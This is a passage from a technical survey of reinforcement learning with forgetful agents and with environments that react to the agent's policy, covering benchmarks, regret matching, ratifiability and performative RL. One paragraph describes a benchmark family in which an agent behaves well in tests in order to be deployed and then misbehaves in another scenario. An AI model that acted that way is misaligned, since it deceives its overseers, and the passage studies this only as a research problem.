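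REINFORCE does not have this problem, because its average update is the slope of the expected return. But policy-gradient and value-based learning are not entirely distinct. A policy-gradient learner that relies on learned values can inherit their faults, and a value-based learner that scored the two paths directly by their complete returns would give the right path 2 and the left path 0. Young and Sutton say the pathologies they describe can occur without bootstrapping. The learner in the table uses complete returns to estimate the value of each state, but it still chooses by looking one step ahead to those shared values.

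For linear estimates more generally, Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) report in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* that Q-learning and SARSA may reach different end points on different runs, including the worst policy. They analyse the learners with differential inclusions, equations that allow several directions of movement at a point. These suit a greedy learner because its direction changes abruptly where two estimates are equal.

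Neural networks can confuse states that have different inputs. Young and Sutton trained small networks on versions of their examples in which every state had its own input. With four hidden units, the learner performed well on all of them, though it was slow on the worst-case version. With two, it usually ended at the inferior policy on that version, and in 7 of 30 runs it kept switching. A larger network can remove this confusion, but it can't help the driver distinguish the two junctions, because they give identical inputs.

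Frequent policy changes are not by themselves evidence of indistinguishable decision points. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) describes rapid policy changes in deep value-based learners and argues that oscillation is unlikely to explain them, because the networks should have been able to represent the values accurately. The counterexamples also do not show that failure is typical. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that SARSA with intermediate values of λ had worked well in practice on partially observable problems.

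### Committing to one choice per observation

Much of the trouble comes from exploring one action at a time. If the driver continues at one junction and exits at the next, the learner gets evidence about a mixture of two policies. In *Consistent exploration improves convergence of reinforcement learning on POMDPs*, Crook and Hayes (2007) proposed a method that explores observation-action pairs consistently, and found that it outperformed SARSA(λ) on randomly generated problems.

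Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026), in *Commit to the Bit*, made a similar change to Q-learning and proved when it works. Their learner picks an option when it enters an observation and keeps it until the observation changes. An option may be a single action or a fixed random mixture of actions. The rest of the algorithm is ordinary Q-learning.

One example is a corridor whose positions all look the same. Always going right earns 0 in total, while leaving at the left end brings a penalty of 1. Ordinary Q-learning failed even in very short corridors because it averages over positions with very different values. The committed version quickly found the best policy. Committing makes the estimates converge to the value at the corridor's entrance, which is the value that matters for choosing whether to enter.

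The driver's junctions also have a single entrance, because every trip starts at the first one and the observation stays the same until the trip leaves the highway. Suppose the learner can always exit, always continue, or continue with probability 2/3 at each junction. The committed estimates converge to 0, 1.17 and 1.33, respectively. The estimate of 1.17 is too high, since always continuing earns 1, but the ranking is correct and the learner picks the planning optimum. It can pick that optimum only if 2/3 is on its list of probabilities, but a list in steps of a tenth would contain 0.7, which also earns about 1.33.

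Eberhard and colleagues proved convergence to the best policy on the list under a broader condition they call rewire-robustness. An observation may have several entrances, as long as changing which entrance the agent uses never changes which policies are best. This condition is weaker than the usual assumption that all states behind an observation share the same optimal action values.

The condition fails if the driver passes a recognisable village between the junctions. The observation then changes, which ends the commitment, and the learner picks again at the second junction. Both junctions are now entrances, and a driver who always entered at the second would do best to exit. With a fixed exploring policy, the estimate for each option becomes a linear function of its probability of continuing, so it is highest at one end of the range unless all options tie. The learner therefore again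 prefers always exiting or always continuing, even when the planning optimum is among its options.

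## How often do learners find the best plan in experiments?

Most of the examples so far come from authors who wanted to show how a learner can fail, so they are a poor guide to how often learners fail. The broadest evidence comes from Tewolde and colleagues, who in 2026 published the first set of benchmark problems for decision making under imperfect recall and ran eight methods on 61 of them.

### Sixty-one forgetful problems

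The problems belong to three families, and their trees have between 86 and about 23 million nodes. The simulation problems extend the earlier example of an agent that reaches the real world only if it behaves well in tests. They can include several scenarios, such as city and motorway driving, and several rounds of deployment, so an agent may behave well in one scenario to get the chance to misbehave in another.

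The detection problems are searches under privacy constraints, like the earlier search for blood donors. The candidates form a network in which the suitable ones are connected in groups, and the agent earns a reward for each suitable candidate it finds. The random problems are abstract trees, 4 to 15 levels deep, with three to five actions at each decision point and payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 1.

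One of the eight methods is Gurobi, a commercial solver that searches for the planning optimum, which is the highest point of a polynomial, and proves that it has found it. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) approaches the same task with a different technique. The other seven methods only climb from their starting point, so they can guarantee at most a KKT point, which is a per-instance solution. They are gradient descent (used here to go uphill), an "optimistic" variant of it, AMSGrad (which adapts its step sizes to past gradients), and four versions of regret matching.

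Each climbing method started from 12 random policies, and the reported result is the median. A run stopped when it was within a millionth of satisfying the KKT condition, after 6,000 iterations, or after four hours (twelve for the three largest detection problems). Gradient descent used the best of four step sizes and AMSGrad the best of 27 settings, while regret matching has no settings to tune.

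| Method | Converged (% of problems) | Matched the best value any method found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| Gradient descent | 72.1 | 44.3 |
| AMSGrad | 98.4 | 60.7 |
| Regret matching | 83.6 | 70.5 |
| Regret matching⁺ | 90.2 | 70.5 |
| Predictive regret matching | 78.7 | 73.8 |

AMSGrad converged most often but found the best value less often than regret matching did, so reliable convergence is not a sign of a good policy. The differences in value were sometimes small. On one detection problem, gradient descent reached 12.70 and the best methods reached 12.84.

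Gurobi finished on only 17 problems. On a detection problem with about 1,000 nodes, it took 84 seconds, compared with 0.13 seconds for gradient descent. On a simulation problem with 540,000 nodes, its best policy when time ran out was worth 6.41, while every climbing method had reached 8.54.

Tewolde and colleagues report that the climbing methods found the planning optimum in all six cases in their main results table where Gurobi had established it. These are all simulation or detection problems. The full results in the appendix add eight more such cases from these two families, and the climbing methods match the optimum there too.

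The climbing methods did less well on the three other problems that Gurobi finished, which are all random trees. On one with about 7,000 nodes, the optimum is 0.53 and the methods had medians of 0.49 or 0.50. On another, with about 12,000 nodes and an optimum of 1.00, their medians were between 0.90 and 0.97. Gurobi also found better policies than these methods on some random trees that it could not finish. On one with 42,000 nodes, it found a policy worth 0.69, compared with 0.55 for gradient descent and 0.65 for AMSGrad and regret matching.

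Climbing usually found the best plan in the problems modelled on real applications, but lost up to a fifth of the achievable payoff in random ones. These results are medians over the 12 runs, so keeping the best run would do at least as well and probably better.

### How regret matching works

Regret matching comes from game theory and is a central part of the strongest poker programs. At each information set, it repeats three steps:

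1. Calculate how fast the expected payoff would rise with each action's probability, and subtract the average of these rates under the current policy. The difference is the action's regret for this round.
2. Add it to the action's running total.
3. Choose each action with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero.

Regret matching⁺ differs only in that it resets negative totals to zero after every round.

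For a driver who starts at p = 1/2, the rates are 3 for continuing and 2 for exiting, with an average of 2.5. Only continuing has a positive total regret, so the next policy is to always continue. At p = 1, exiting has a regret of 2. The totals are then 0.5 for continuing and 2 for exiting, and p drops to 0.2. The next two values of p are 0.656 and 0.664, already close to the optimum of 2/3. The early jumps are large because the totals are small. The steps shrink as the totals grow, without anyone setting a step size.

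When Tewolde and colleagues ran their experiments, no theorem guaranteed that regret matching⁺ would converge outside special cases. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) later proved, in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (ICLR 2026), that it comes within ε of satisfying the KKT condition after a number of iterations that grows at most as 1/ε⁴. The bound is 1/ε⁸ if there are several information sets and all totals start at zero, as they usually do. The proof works because, as in the driver's run, the totals keep growing while the policy is far from a KKT point, and every step raises the payoff once the totals are large enough.

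The theorem does not cover plain regret matching, which can take exponentially long even when it starts from a uniform mixture. If an action's total is −100 and rises by 1 per round, the method doesn't try it again for 100 rounds, and Anagnostides and colleagues built games in which these delays keep growing. Such games may be unusual, since plain regret matching did almost as well as regret matching⁺ on the benchmark. The theorem doesn't explain the speed of either method, because with ε at one millionth, 1/ε⁴ is 10²⁴, far above the limit of 6,000 iterations.

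### Problems that defeat every climbing method

The problem mentioned earlier, in which gradient methods and regret matching all end up arbitrarily far below the best plan, comes from the benchmark paper's appendix. It is a polynomial that corresponds to a very long road. One version has 100 junctions. The payoff is 0.1 for leaving at any of the first 50, −1.9 for leaving at a later one, and 8.1 for reaching the end. If the driver continues with probability *p* at each junction, the expected payoff is 10(p⁵⁰ − 0.1)².

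The expected payoff falls as *p* rises from 0 to about 0.955, so every climbing method that starts in that range ends up always exiting, which yields a payoff of 0.1. With 12 random starts, all 12 would still fail about 58 per cent of the time. A longer road makes failure even more likely.

Gradient descent and regret matching behave differently in two other examples. In one, the best policies are at p = 0 and p = 1, and there is a local optimum at p = 1/2 worth a ninth as much. Gradient descent stays at 1/2 if it starts nearby, while regret matching jumps to one of the ends on its first step. In the other, the payoff is 16p²(1 − p)², which is highest at 1/2 and zero at both ends. Regret matching makes the same jump and stays there, because the slope at the ends is also zero.

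All eight methods work from the whole tree rather than from experience, so they can calculate exact gradients with one pass through it in each direction. A reinforcement learner must estimate the gradient from sampled episodes and may visit some information sets very rarely. The benchmark therefore shows where a learner would tend to settle if its sampling errors averaged out. In practice, those errors could push it off a saddle point or leave it far from any solution when training ends. Tewolde and colleagues leave reinforcement learning on larger problems to future work.

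### Learners that sample

Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, tested learners that do sample, and the results were much worse. They wanted policies that a person can read, in the form of a decision tree, which is a few yes-or-no questions about the situation followed by an action. They used a scheme from Topin and colleagues in which the agent can either move or ask a question at each step, and sees only the answers it has received since its last move. In this scheme, a decision tree is a deterministic memoryless policy.

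The paper's main task is a grid of four cells, where the agent earns 1 for every move it makes in the bottom-right cell. It earns a smaller reward, ζ (zeta), between 0 and 1, for each question it asks. In the best tree, the agent asks whether it is in the left half, then moves right if it is and down if it isn't. With ζ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the paper's formulas give this tree an expected return of about 74, compared with 50 for a tree in which the agent asks nothing and always moves the same way.

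Tossing a coin between right and down at every step, without asking any questions, earns about 98. The target was thus the best deterministic policy, which falls well short of the planning optimum. This counts against policy-gradient learning in particular, because a learner that found the coin toss would have beaten the target, but the experimenters kept only its most probable action, which reduces the coin toss to a tree with no questions. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that policy-gradient learning is a poor fit for their goal and include it for completeness.

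The experiments covered Q-learning, SARSA and policy gradient, plus an "asymmetric" version of each. Asymmetric Q-learning and SARSA keep a second table of estimates during training that uses the agent's true position, which the final policy cannot use. Each algorithm was run 100 times at each of 100 values of ζ. None found the one-question tree often, and the most common result was the tree with no questions. At ζ = 0.5, Q-learning produced that tree in almost every run.

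The update rule may explain this. In the left half, no move earns an immediate reward and every move leads back to the same observation, so one-step Q-learning gives all four moves the same estimate, as it did at A in Pendrith and McGarity's two-decision example. The asymmetric version can take into account that going right leads to a better cell, and the asymmetric forms of Q-learning and SARSA did find the one-question tree more often.

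A second experiment at ζ = 0.5 covered hundreds of combinations of settings, with ten runs of a million steps for each. Q-learning found the best tree in 3 per cent of runs. When it was given the agent's position, it found the best policy in 50 per cent. Both figures include many badly chosen settings, which is why the success rate was only half even on the easier task with the position given. With their best settings, asymmetric Q-learning and asymmetric SARSA each succeeded in all 10 runs, and policy gradient succeeded in 4 out of 10. The task can therefore be learned, but only with careful tuning and access to hidden information during training.

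Kohler and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to partial observability, and a control experiment supports this explanation. They replaced the grid with a task in which the agent sorts four data points into two classes and the next point is random whatever the agent does. This makes the task equivalent to a fully observed one, and all three standard learners consistently found the best tree. But it also removes any need to plan ahead, so the experiment doesn't show that forgetting alone caused the failures.

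Larger learners had similar trouble. CartPole is a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, with a top score of 200. When neural networks were trained on it to produce trees at most two questions deep, the best settings averaged 139 for a version of PPO and 53 for a version of DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network. Training an ordinary network first and then fitting a tree to its behaviour typically gave about 185, and the paper recommends this indirect method to other researchers.

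### How much forgetting costs

The best plan for a forgetful agent may earn little, so a low payoff does not always mean that the learner has found a poor policy. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of recall as the payoff of the best plan for an agent that remembers everything it once knew, divided by the payoff of the best plan for the forgetful agent. A driver who remembered passing the first junction would always get home and earn 4, instead of 4/3 on average, so the value of recall is 3.

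They prove that in single-agent problems only absentmindedness and chance events can make the ratio exceed 1. When neither is present, some fixed plan leads to the best outcome, and the agent can follow it without remembering anything. The earlier game in which right-right gives 2 and left-left gives 1 has neither. Forgetting doesn't reduce the planner's best payoff there, but a learner can still get stuck at left-left and receive half as much.

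For absentmindedness without chance events, the bound comes from choosing actions at random, in the same proportions as they appear on the path to the best outcome. Getting home takes one "continue" and one "exit", so the driver tosses a fair coin at each junction and gets home a quarter of the time. Forgetting can therefore reduce the payoff by at most a factor of four. The actual factor is three because some other trips end at the motel, which is worth 1.

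The factor by which memory raises an agent's reward can grow exponentially with the number of visits. Suppose an agent earns 1 only if it plays left five times and then right five times. If it can't remember how many moves it has made, its best plan is to toss a coin for each move, which succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, whereas an agent with memory can succeed every time.

Chance events have a milder effect. If chance picks one of *n* options and the agent must name it twice, but forgets it before the second time, its best plan succeeds with probability 1/*n*. Berker and colleagues prove a general bound based on how much the chance events branch, and show that the product of the two bounds applies to problems with both features. Calculating the exact ratio is NP-hard.

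Memory never lowers the payoff of the best plan for a single agent, but it can add worse solutions where a learner can get stuck. In one example from Berker and colleagues, the forgetful agent has only one per-instance solution, which is also the best plan and earns 1. With perfect recall, that plan is still the best, but there is a second per-instance solution that earns almost nothing. In this second solution, the agent avoids a branch because it would act badly there, and it never corrects that behaviour because it never reaches the branch. They exclude such solutions by requiring sensible behaviour even in situations that arise only through small random errors. A learner that keeps exploring makes errors of this kind, so it has some chance of escaping.

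## What do value-based learners do when the environment reacts to their policy?

In the problems so far, the environment responded only to the agent's actions. Value-based learning faces a new difficulty when the environment also responds to the agent's policy. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of an autonomous car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style is in use, so they treat the car the same way every day, and careful driving probably does better. Suppose the manufacturer then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully. People learn that these cars give way and start cutting in front of them, which makes journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit. The random trial measured the value of a careful day under a mixed policy,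 which differs from the value of always driving carefully.

### Newcomblike decision processes

Bell and colleagues model such cases as Newcomblike decision processes, whose rewards and transitions may depend on the policy π as well as the action. They assume finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor γ below 1. The agent observes its state, so it forgets nothing that matters. Most of their examples have a single state and γ = 0, so each episode consists of one choice and one reward.

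Their version of Newcomb's problem is of this kind. Let *p* be the probability that the policy takes only the opaque box. The predictor knows *p* but not which action the agent will sample, and fills the opaque box with probability *p*.

| Action | Reward if the box is full | Reward if the box is empty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Two-box | 15 | 5 | 10p + 5 |

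Two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing for every value of *p*. But the average reward of the whole policy is

p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which rises from 5 for always two-boxing to 10 for always one-boxing. The planning optimum is therefore p = 1. (A predictor that forecasts the action itself, with a fixed accuracy, gives an ordinary decision process instead.)

Bell and colleagues mostly study continuous processes, where a small change in the policy only slightly changes the rewards and transitions. They expect this to be realistic because even a predictor with access to an agent's source code may be unable to read off the exact action probabilities, and would then have to estimate them by running the code many times.

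Q-learning is based on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the value of the best action available there. A continuous process always has a planning optimum, but that optimum need not satisfy the equation. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the state is worth 10 under the planning optimum, while the better action, two-boxing, is worth 15.

### Ratifiable policies

Some philosophers hold that a decision is rational only if the acts it selects are the best ones given that the agent has made that decision. This view is called ratificationism. Bell and colleagues apply it by treating the policy as the decision and each action drawn from it as an act. Let q(a | s) be the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* when the environment responds to π and the agent follows π afterwards. They define two conditions:

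- A policy is **strongly ratifiable** if every action it ever takes in a state has the highest q of all the actions available there.
- A policy is **weakly ratifiable** if all the actions it ever takes in a state have the same q. Actions that it never takes may be better.

Always two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem. Always one-boxing is weakly ratifiable, but so is every deterministic policy in any process, because a single action is trivially as good as itself.

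A strongly ratifiable policy resembles a per-instance solution, since the test for each changes one action while holding the policy fixed. Taylor's proof that every planning optimum passes the per-instance test assumes that a small change in the policy affects the payoff only through the actions of its instances. Here, such a change also affects the environment's response. If the agent raises *p* by a small amount δ in Newcomb's problem, it loses 5δ by giving up the transparent box more often and gains 10δ because the opaque box is full more often. The ratifiability test counts only the loss, because it holds the policy fixed.

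The planning optimum can fail even the weak test. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, action 1 always pays 1 more than action 2, but both rewards fall by 100(p − 1/2)², where *p* is the probability of action 1. The best policy is p = 0.505, with an average reward of about 0.5. It isn't weakly ratifiable, because it takes both actions although one is better. The only strongly ratifiable policy always takes action 1, for a reward of −24. (This figure and the other average rewards below are calculations from the paper's formulas, not experimental results.)

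### Why a learner that settles must two-box

The paper's central theorem applies to any value-based learner that meets two conditions. First, the probability that it takes an action with the highest or very nearly the highest estimated value must tend to 1. Second, if its policy converges, its value estimates must converge to the true values under the final policy. If such a learner's policy converges, the final policy is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often.

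The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the policy converges to one that takes action *b* with positive probability even though action *a* is better. The estimates converge to the true values, so the estimate for *a* eventually stays above the estimate for *b*. A learner that is greedy in the limit then takes *b* with a probability that shrinks to zero, which contradicts the assumption.

Bell and colleagues show that Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA meet the condition on the estimates in any continuous process, provided the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state-action pair, explores forever and uses suitable step sizes. The theorem also covers neural networks, as long as their estimates converge to the true values.

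In Newcomb's problem, a learner that meets these conditions and converges must therefore end up always two-boxing, for a reward of 5 instead of 10. For example, if an ε-greedy learner explores 5 per cent of the time and favours one-boxing, then one-boxing is worth 9.5 and two-boxing 14.5, so accurate estimates would make it switch. Once it favours two-boxing, those values fall to 0.5 and 5.5, but two-boxing is still worth more, so accurate estimates would not make it switch back.

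Without endless exploration, only the weak version of the result holds. A learner that starts by one-boxing and stops trying the other action early enough can keep one-boxing forever, because it never learns that two-boxing pays more. More exploration can therefore prevent a learner from settling on the best policy in Newcomb's problem, although it protects against settling on a poor one in an ordinary decision process.

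### Ratifiable policies as equilibria

Every continuous Newcomblike decision process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues prove this with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is related to the Brouwer theorem used to show that learners that confuse states have fixed points. Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy. Suppose an agent must choose between two cities, and an assassin who knows its policy waits in whichever city the agent is more likely to choose, or in the first city if they are equally likely. The second city is safer if the agent chooses the first at least half the time, and the first is safer otherwise. No policy is ratifiable, because under every policy the agent chooses the more dangerous city at least half the time.

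When the environment is an opponent who follows the same policy as the agent in a symmetric game, the ratifiable policies have a familiar description. A policy is strongly ratifiable exactly when both players using it form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The paper's example is a coordination game where both players get 2 if they both choose *a*, 1 if they both choose *b*, and nothing if they choose differently. If the policy chooses *a* with probability *x*, then *a* is worth 2x and *b* is worth 1 − x. There are three ratifiable policies:

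| Probability of *a* | Value of *a* | Value of *b* | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The planning optimum, always choosing *a*, is one of them, but the theorem doesn't establish which one a learner will reach. A learner that mostly chooses *b* estimates a higher value for *b* and is likely to stay with it, much as the policy-gradient learner in the forgetful game could get stuck at left-left.

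Ratifiability leads to a good outcome in a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the policy and plays a best response to it, because a ratifiable policy must then be a maximin strategy. Such a strategy gives the agent the highest payoff it can guarantee against any opponent. Bell and colleagues report that some value-based learners find the best policy, choosing each move a third of the time, in ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy.

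### Death in Damascus and the Repellor Problem

A learner may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, a decision problem from a 1976 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, an agent chooses to spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Death has predicted the agent's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the agent does. The agent earns 10 if it avoids Death and 0 if it doesn't.

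If the agent chooses Damascus with probability *p*, its average reward is 20*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 5 at *p* = 1/2. This is also the only ratifiable policy, because at any other value of *p* the city the agent visits less often is safer. An ε-greedy learner cannot adopt this policy, since it always gives one action probability 1 − ε. If the learner keeps exploring, its policy cannot converge.

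Such a learner can still visit each city half the time by alternating between its two policies. With 5 per cent exploration, it then earns only 0.95 on average, because Death responds to the current policy, not the long-run average. The driver's ε-greedy learner also gained nothing by switching between two nearly deterministic policies.

A softmax learner can mix actions evenly, and so could in principle settle in Damascus and Aleppo. To show that softmax can fail too, Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem. It has three actions in a cycle, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the expected reward of action *i* is

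pᵢ₊₁ + 4 · 13³ · pᵢ · (p₁ − 1/4)(p₂ − 1/4)(p₃ − 1/4),

where the second term applies only if all three probabilities are at least 1/4, and p₄ means p₁. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each action a third of the time.

Close to that policy, the second term is about 5.1pᵢ. If the learner becomes slightly more likely to choose an action, that action's reward rises, so the learner chooses it still more and the policy moves away from the even mixture. Further out, the second term vanishes and the first pulls the policy back towards the centre. Bell and colleagues prove that the policy almost surely never converges if the learner explores forever, uses the same step size for every action, and turns small differences between estimates into ever larger differences between probabilities. A softmax learner whose temperature falls to zero meets the last condition.

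### Softmax learners in a lopsided Damascus

The Repellor Problem is artificial, and softmax learners converged to ratifiable policies in many of the paper's experiments. The main experiment used Asymmetric Death in Damascus, in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability *x*, going to Damascus is worth 10x and going to Aleppo is worth 10 − 5x. These are equal at x = 2/3, where both are worth 6.67. Bell and colleagues chose this version because a softmax learner at a very high temperature mixes evenly whatever its estimates are. An even mix is also the answer to the original problem, so there they couldn't have told whether the learner had learned it.

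They set the temperature at step *n* to n^(−α), so a larger α means faster cooling. After 5,000 steps, the temperature is about 0.08 with α = 0.3, 0.014 with α = 0.5 and 0.0002 with α = 1. They counted a run as successful if the learner's estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 steps, since a learner that always went to Aleppo would earn only 5 there. They did 20,000 runs for each value of α, spaced 0.025 apart, and 510,000 runs for each value between 0.5 and 0.55, spaced 0.005 apart.

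The learner converged reliably to the mixed policy when cooling was slow enough. A learner that cools too fast becomes almost greedy before its estimates are accurate, and then seldom tries the other city again. The larger number of runs was meant to examine a kink in the success rate at α = 0.5. The kink appeared consistently, but the paper doesn't explain it.

In this problem, the ratifiable policy is also the planning optimum. The experiment therefore shows that softmax learners can find a mixed ratifiable policy, but it can't show what they would do if a non-ratifiable policy were better.

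### How often each action can occur

A learner whose policy never converges may still take each action a stable fraction of the time. Bell and colleagues prove three necessary conditions for these fractions to stabilize in single-state problems, for learners such as ε-greedy ones whose exploration fades to zero. The conditions depend on the reward each action would bring if the agent were certain to take it.

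1. All actions with a positive long-run frequency must earn the same when the agent takes them with certainty.
2. If more than one action has a positive frequency, then for each of them some other action must do at least as well while the agent is certain to take the first. Otherwise the learner would never leave it.
3. Suppose an action has a long-run frequency of zero although the learner tries it infinitely often, mostly while following one of the frequent actions. Then either it does no better than the frequent actions when tried during at least one of them, or it earns less than they do once the agent takes it with certainty.

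The symmetrical Death in Damascus meets the first two conditions, since going to either city earns 0 when the agent is certain to go there, and going to the other would then earn 10. In the asymmetric version, an agent certain to go to Aleppo earns 5 and one certain to go to Damascus earns 0, so by the first condition the learner cannot visit both with positive frequency. The third condition rules out going to Damascus nearly all the time. If an ε-greedy learner explores both cities equally often and its frequencies converge, it must therefore go to Aleppo nearly always and earn about 5, compared with 6.67 for the softmax learner.

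In Newcomb's problem, a policy of one-boxing with certainty earns 10 and a policy of two-boxing with certainty earns 5, so under these conditions only one of the two can have a positive frequency, but it can be either. A learner can one-box nearly all the time if its policy keeps changing. Suppose it starts by one-boxing and occasionally tries two-boxing, which pays about 15 because the predictor expects one-boxing. The estimated value of two-boxing rises above 10, and the learner switches. The predictor then expects two-boxing, so two-boxing pays only about 5. Its estimated value soon falls below that of one-boxing, which has hardly changed. The learner switches back, and the cycle repeats.

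With 5 per cent exploration and small steps, this learner favours one-boxing about 94 per cent of the time and earns about 9.5 on average. If exploration fades slowly enough, that fraction tends to 1. This is consistent with the central theorem, because the learner keeps returning to two-boxing and so never converges. But a learner that starts by two-boxing keeps two-boxing, because one-boxing yields almost no reward when the predictor expects two-boxing. A softmax learner at a fixed temperature has only one balance point, where it one-boxes less than 1 per cent of the time if the temperature is 1.

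### Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors

Bell and colleagues suspect that in some problems not even the frequencies converge. Their candidate is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who draws moves from the same policy, where the agent gains 1 for a win and loses 10 for a defeat. The only ratifiable policy is again to choose each move a third of the time. It is also the worst policy available, earning −3 on average because the agent wins a third of the games and loses a third. Always choosing rock draws every game and earns 0.

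Ratifiability would thus be a poor outcome, but the learner apparently doesn't reach it. Suppose a player who mixes evenly becomes 2 percentage points more likely to choose rock and 1 point less likely to choose each of the other moves, and the opponent makes the same change. In the ordinary game, the value of rock stays the same, because its chances of beating scissors and of losing to paper fall equally. In the loss-averse game, a defeat counts ten times as much as a win, so the value of rock rises by 0.09. The value of paper rises even more, by 0.12, while that of scissors falls by 0.21. The policy therefore tends to spiral away from the even mixture instead of circling around it.

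The paper plots five runs of a softmax learner with temperature 1/log t, which estimates the value of each move as its average past reward. Its probability of choosing rock does not appear to settle. In five further runs, an ε-greedy learner with 1 per cent exploration oscillated between moves, and each period was longer than the last. Periods should lengthen when the estimates average all past rewards, because shifting them takes more and more games.

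Bell and colleagues tried but failed to prove that slow-cooling softmax learners never converge in this game and that ε-greedy learners have no limiting frequencies. Both claims remain conjectures, and five runs are only weak evidence about what happens in the limit. Non-convergence has a precedent in game theory. In fictitious play, each player responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past moves. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that this process can cycle forever, although it always converges in two-player zero-sum games such as ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

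### Stable and optimal policies in later work

Bell and colleagues studied only simple value-based learners. They left policy-gradient and model-based learners to future work, and suggested adding partial observability and imperfect memory to the setting. They also expect most real environments to be only partly Newcomblike, since most of what surrounds an autonomous car, for example, reacts to the car's actions and not to its policy.

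Most of the later research uses different terms. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) calls a policy performatively stable if it is the best response to the environment it produces, and performatively optimal if it earns the most once the environment has responded. These correspond to a strongly ratifiable policy and the planning optimum, respectively. Mandal and colleagues cite the paper by Bell and colleagues as a possible exception to the lack of work on environments that react to the policy, but write that its setting does not lead to a notion of equilibrium. However, ratifiability is such a notion, and Bell and colleagues had proved that ratifiable policies exist.

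Mandal and colleagues analyse repeated retraining, in which the learner deploys a policy, observes the resulting environment, and then deploys the policy that would be best if that environment stayed fixed. In Newcomb's problem, this leads to two-boxing after one round. In Death in Damascus, the agent would switch cities every round. To prevent such oscillations, Mandal and colleagues subtract a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared visit frequencies, which favours mixed policies. They prove that retraining then converges to a stable policy for the penalised problem if the environment responds smoothly and λ is large enough.

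The calculation is short for Death in Damascus. If the last policy went to Damascus with probability *p*, the next one goes there with probability

1/2 − (10/λ)(p − 1/2),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. The distance from 1/2 shrinks each time if λ is above 10, and grows if it is below 10. The penalty also changes the solution where the best policy isn't mixed. With λ = 10, a learner in Newcomb's problem would one-box a quarter of the time, but only because the penalty rewards variety.

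*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the assumption of a smooth response by considering mixtures of policies. The learner draws a policy at the start of each episode, and the environment reacts to that policy. The mixture is stable if no single alternative policy would have earned more on average in the same environments. When the assassin always waits in the likelier city, no single policy is stable, but a mixture can come close. Suppose safety is worth 10 and the learner chooses the first city with probability 0.51 in half its episodes and 0.49 in the other half. It earns 4.9 on average, and any fixed alternative would earn 5 in the same environments, so the mixture is within 0.1 of being stable.

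In problems with several states, Mandal distinguishes local from global stability. Local stability weights each state by how often the learner's own policies visit it, while global stability weights it by how often the alternative policy would. A learning rule that adjusts the action probabilities in each state separately reaches local stability in any environment, however abruptly the environment reacts. Global stability is sometimes impossible. In Mandal's example, a chain of states leads either to a permanent reward or to nothing. Some mixture of policies is locally stable there, but every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

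The results so far concern stable policies, which can have much lower returns than the best policy. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the planning optimum instead. Their algorithm deploys pairs of slightly different policies and compares the returns, so its estimates include the environment's reaction. They prove that it gets close to the optimum in polynomial time if the objective includes a bonus for randomness large enough to outweigh the environment's shifts. This condition excludes strongly reactive environments unless the bonus dominates the objective.

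*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) extends the policy-gradient method with terms for how the rewards and transitions change with the policy. In the paper's experiments, this method earned more reward than two methods that aim for stability. Its guarantee is weaker than the word "optimal" suggests, since it allows a shortfall of 1/(1 − γ) plus an error that shrinks with training. If each reward is between 0 and 1, that shortfall is as large as the most any policy can earn in total.

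A learner can also avoid the restriction to ratifiable policies by assigning values to whole policies. Bell and colleagues note that earlier work on such learners usually found that they converge to the best of the policies they consider. Aryal and colleagues built an agent that chooses this way from a list of candidate policies, some of them random. In their Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and the predictor's accuracy ranges from 0.5 to 1. Whatever the opaque box holds, two-boxing yields 1 more than one-boxing, so it is the only ratifiable policy even when the predictor is perfect. Their agent one-boxes whenever the accuracy is above 0.55, which is optimal, and it also finds the best policies in Asymmetric Death in Damascus and the coordination game. But it starts with the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it has nothing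 to learn in these problems.

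## When does a learner take only one box in Newcomb's problem?

In online discussions of Newcomb's problem, some people say that any reinforcement learner will learn to take only the opaque box because one-boxing earns more money. Bell and colleagues proved that a value-based learner that keeps exploring and settles on a policy must end up taking both boxes. These claims seem to conflict, but both can be true because they concern different predictors.

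The payoffs are the same as in the last section. The opaque box holds 10 or nothing, the transparent box always holds 5, and *p* is the probability that the policy one-boxes. Three kinds of predictor are worth separating:

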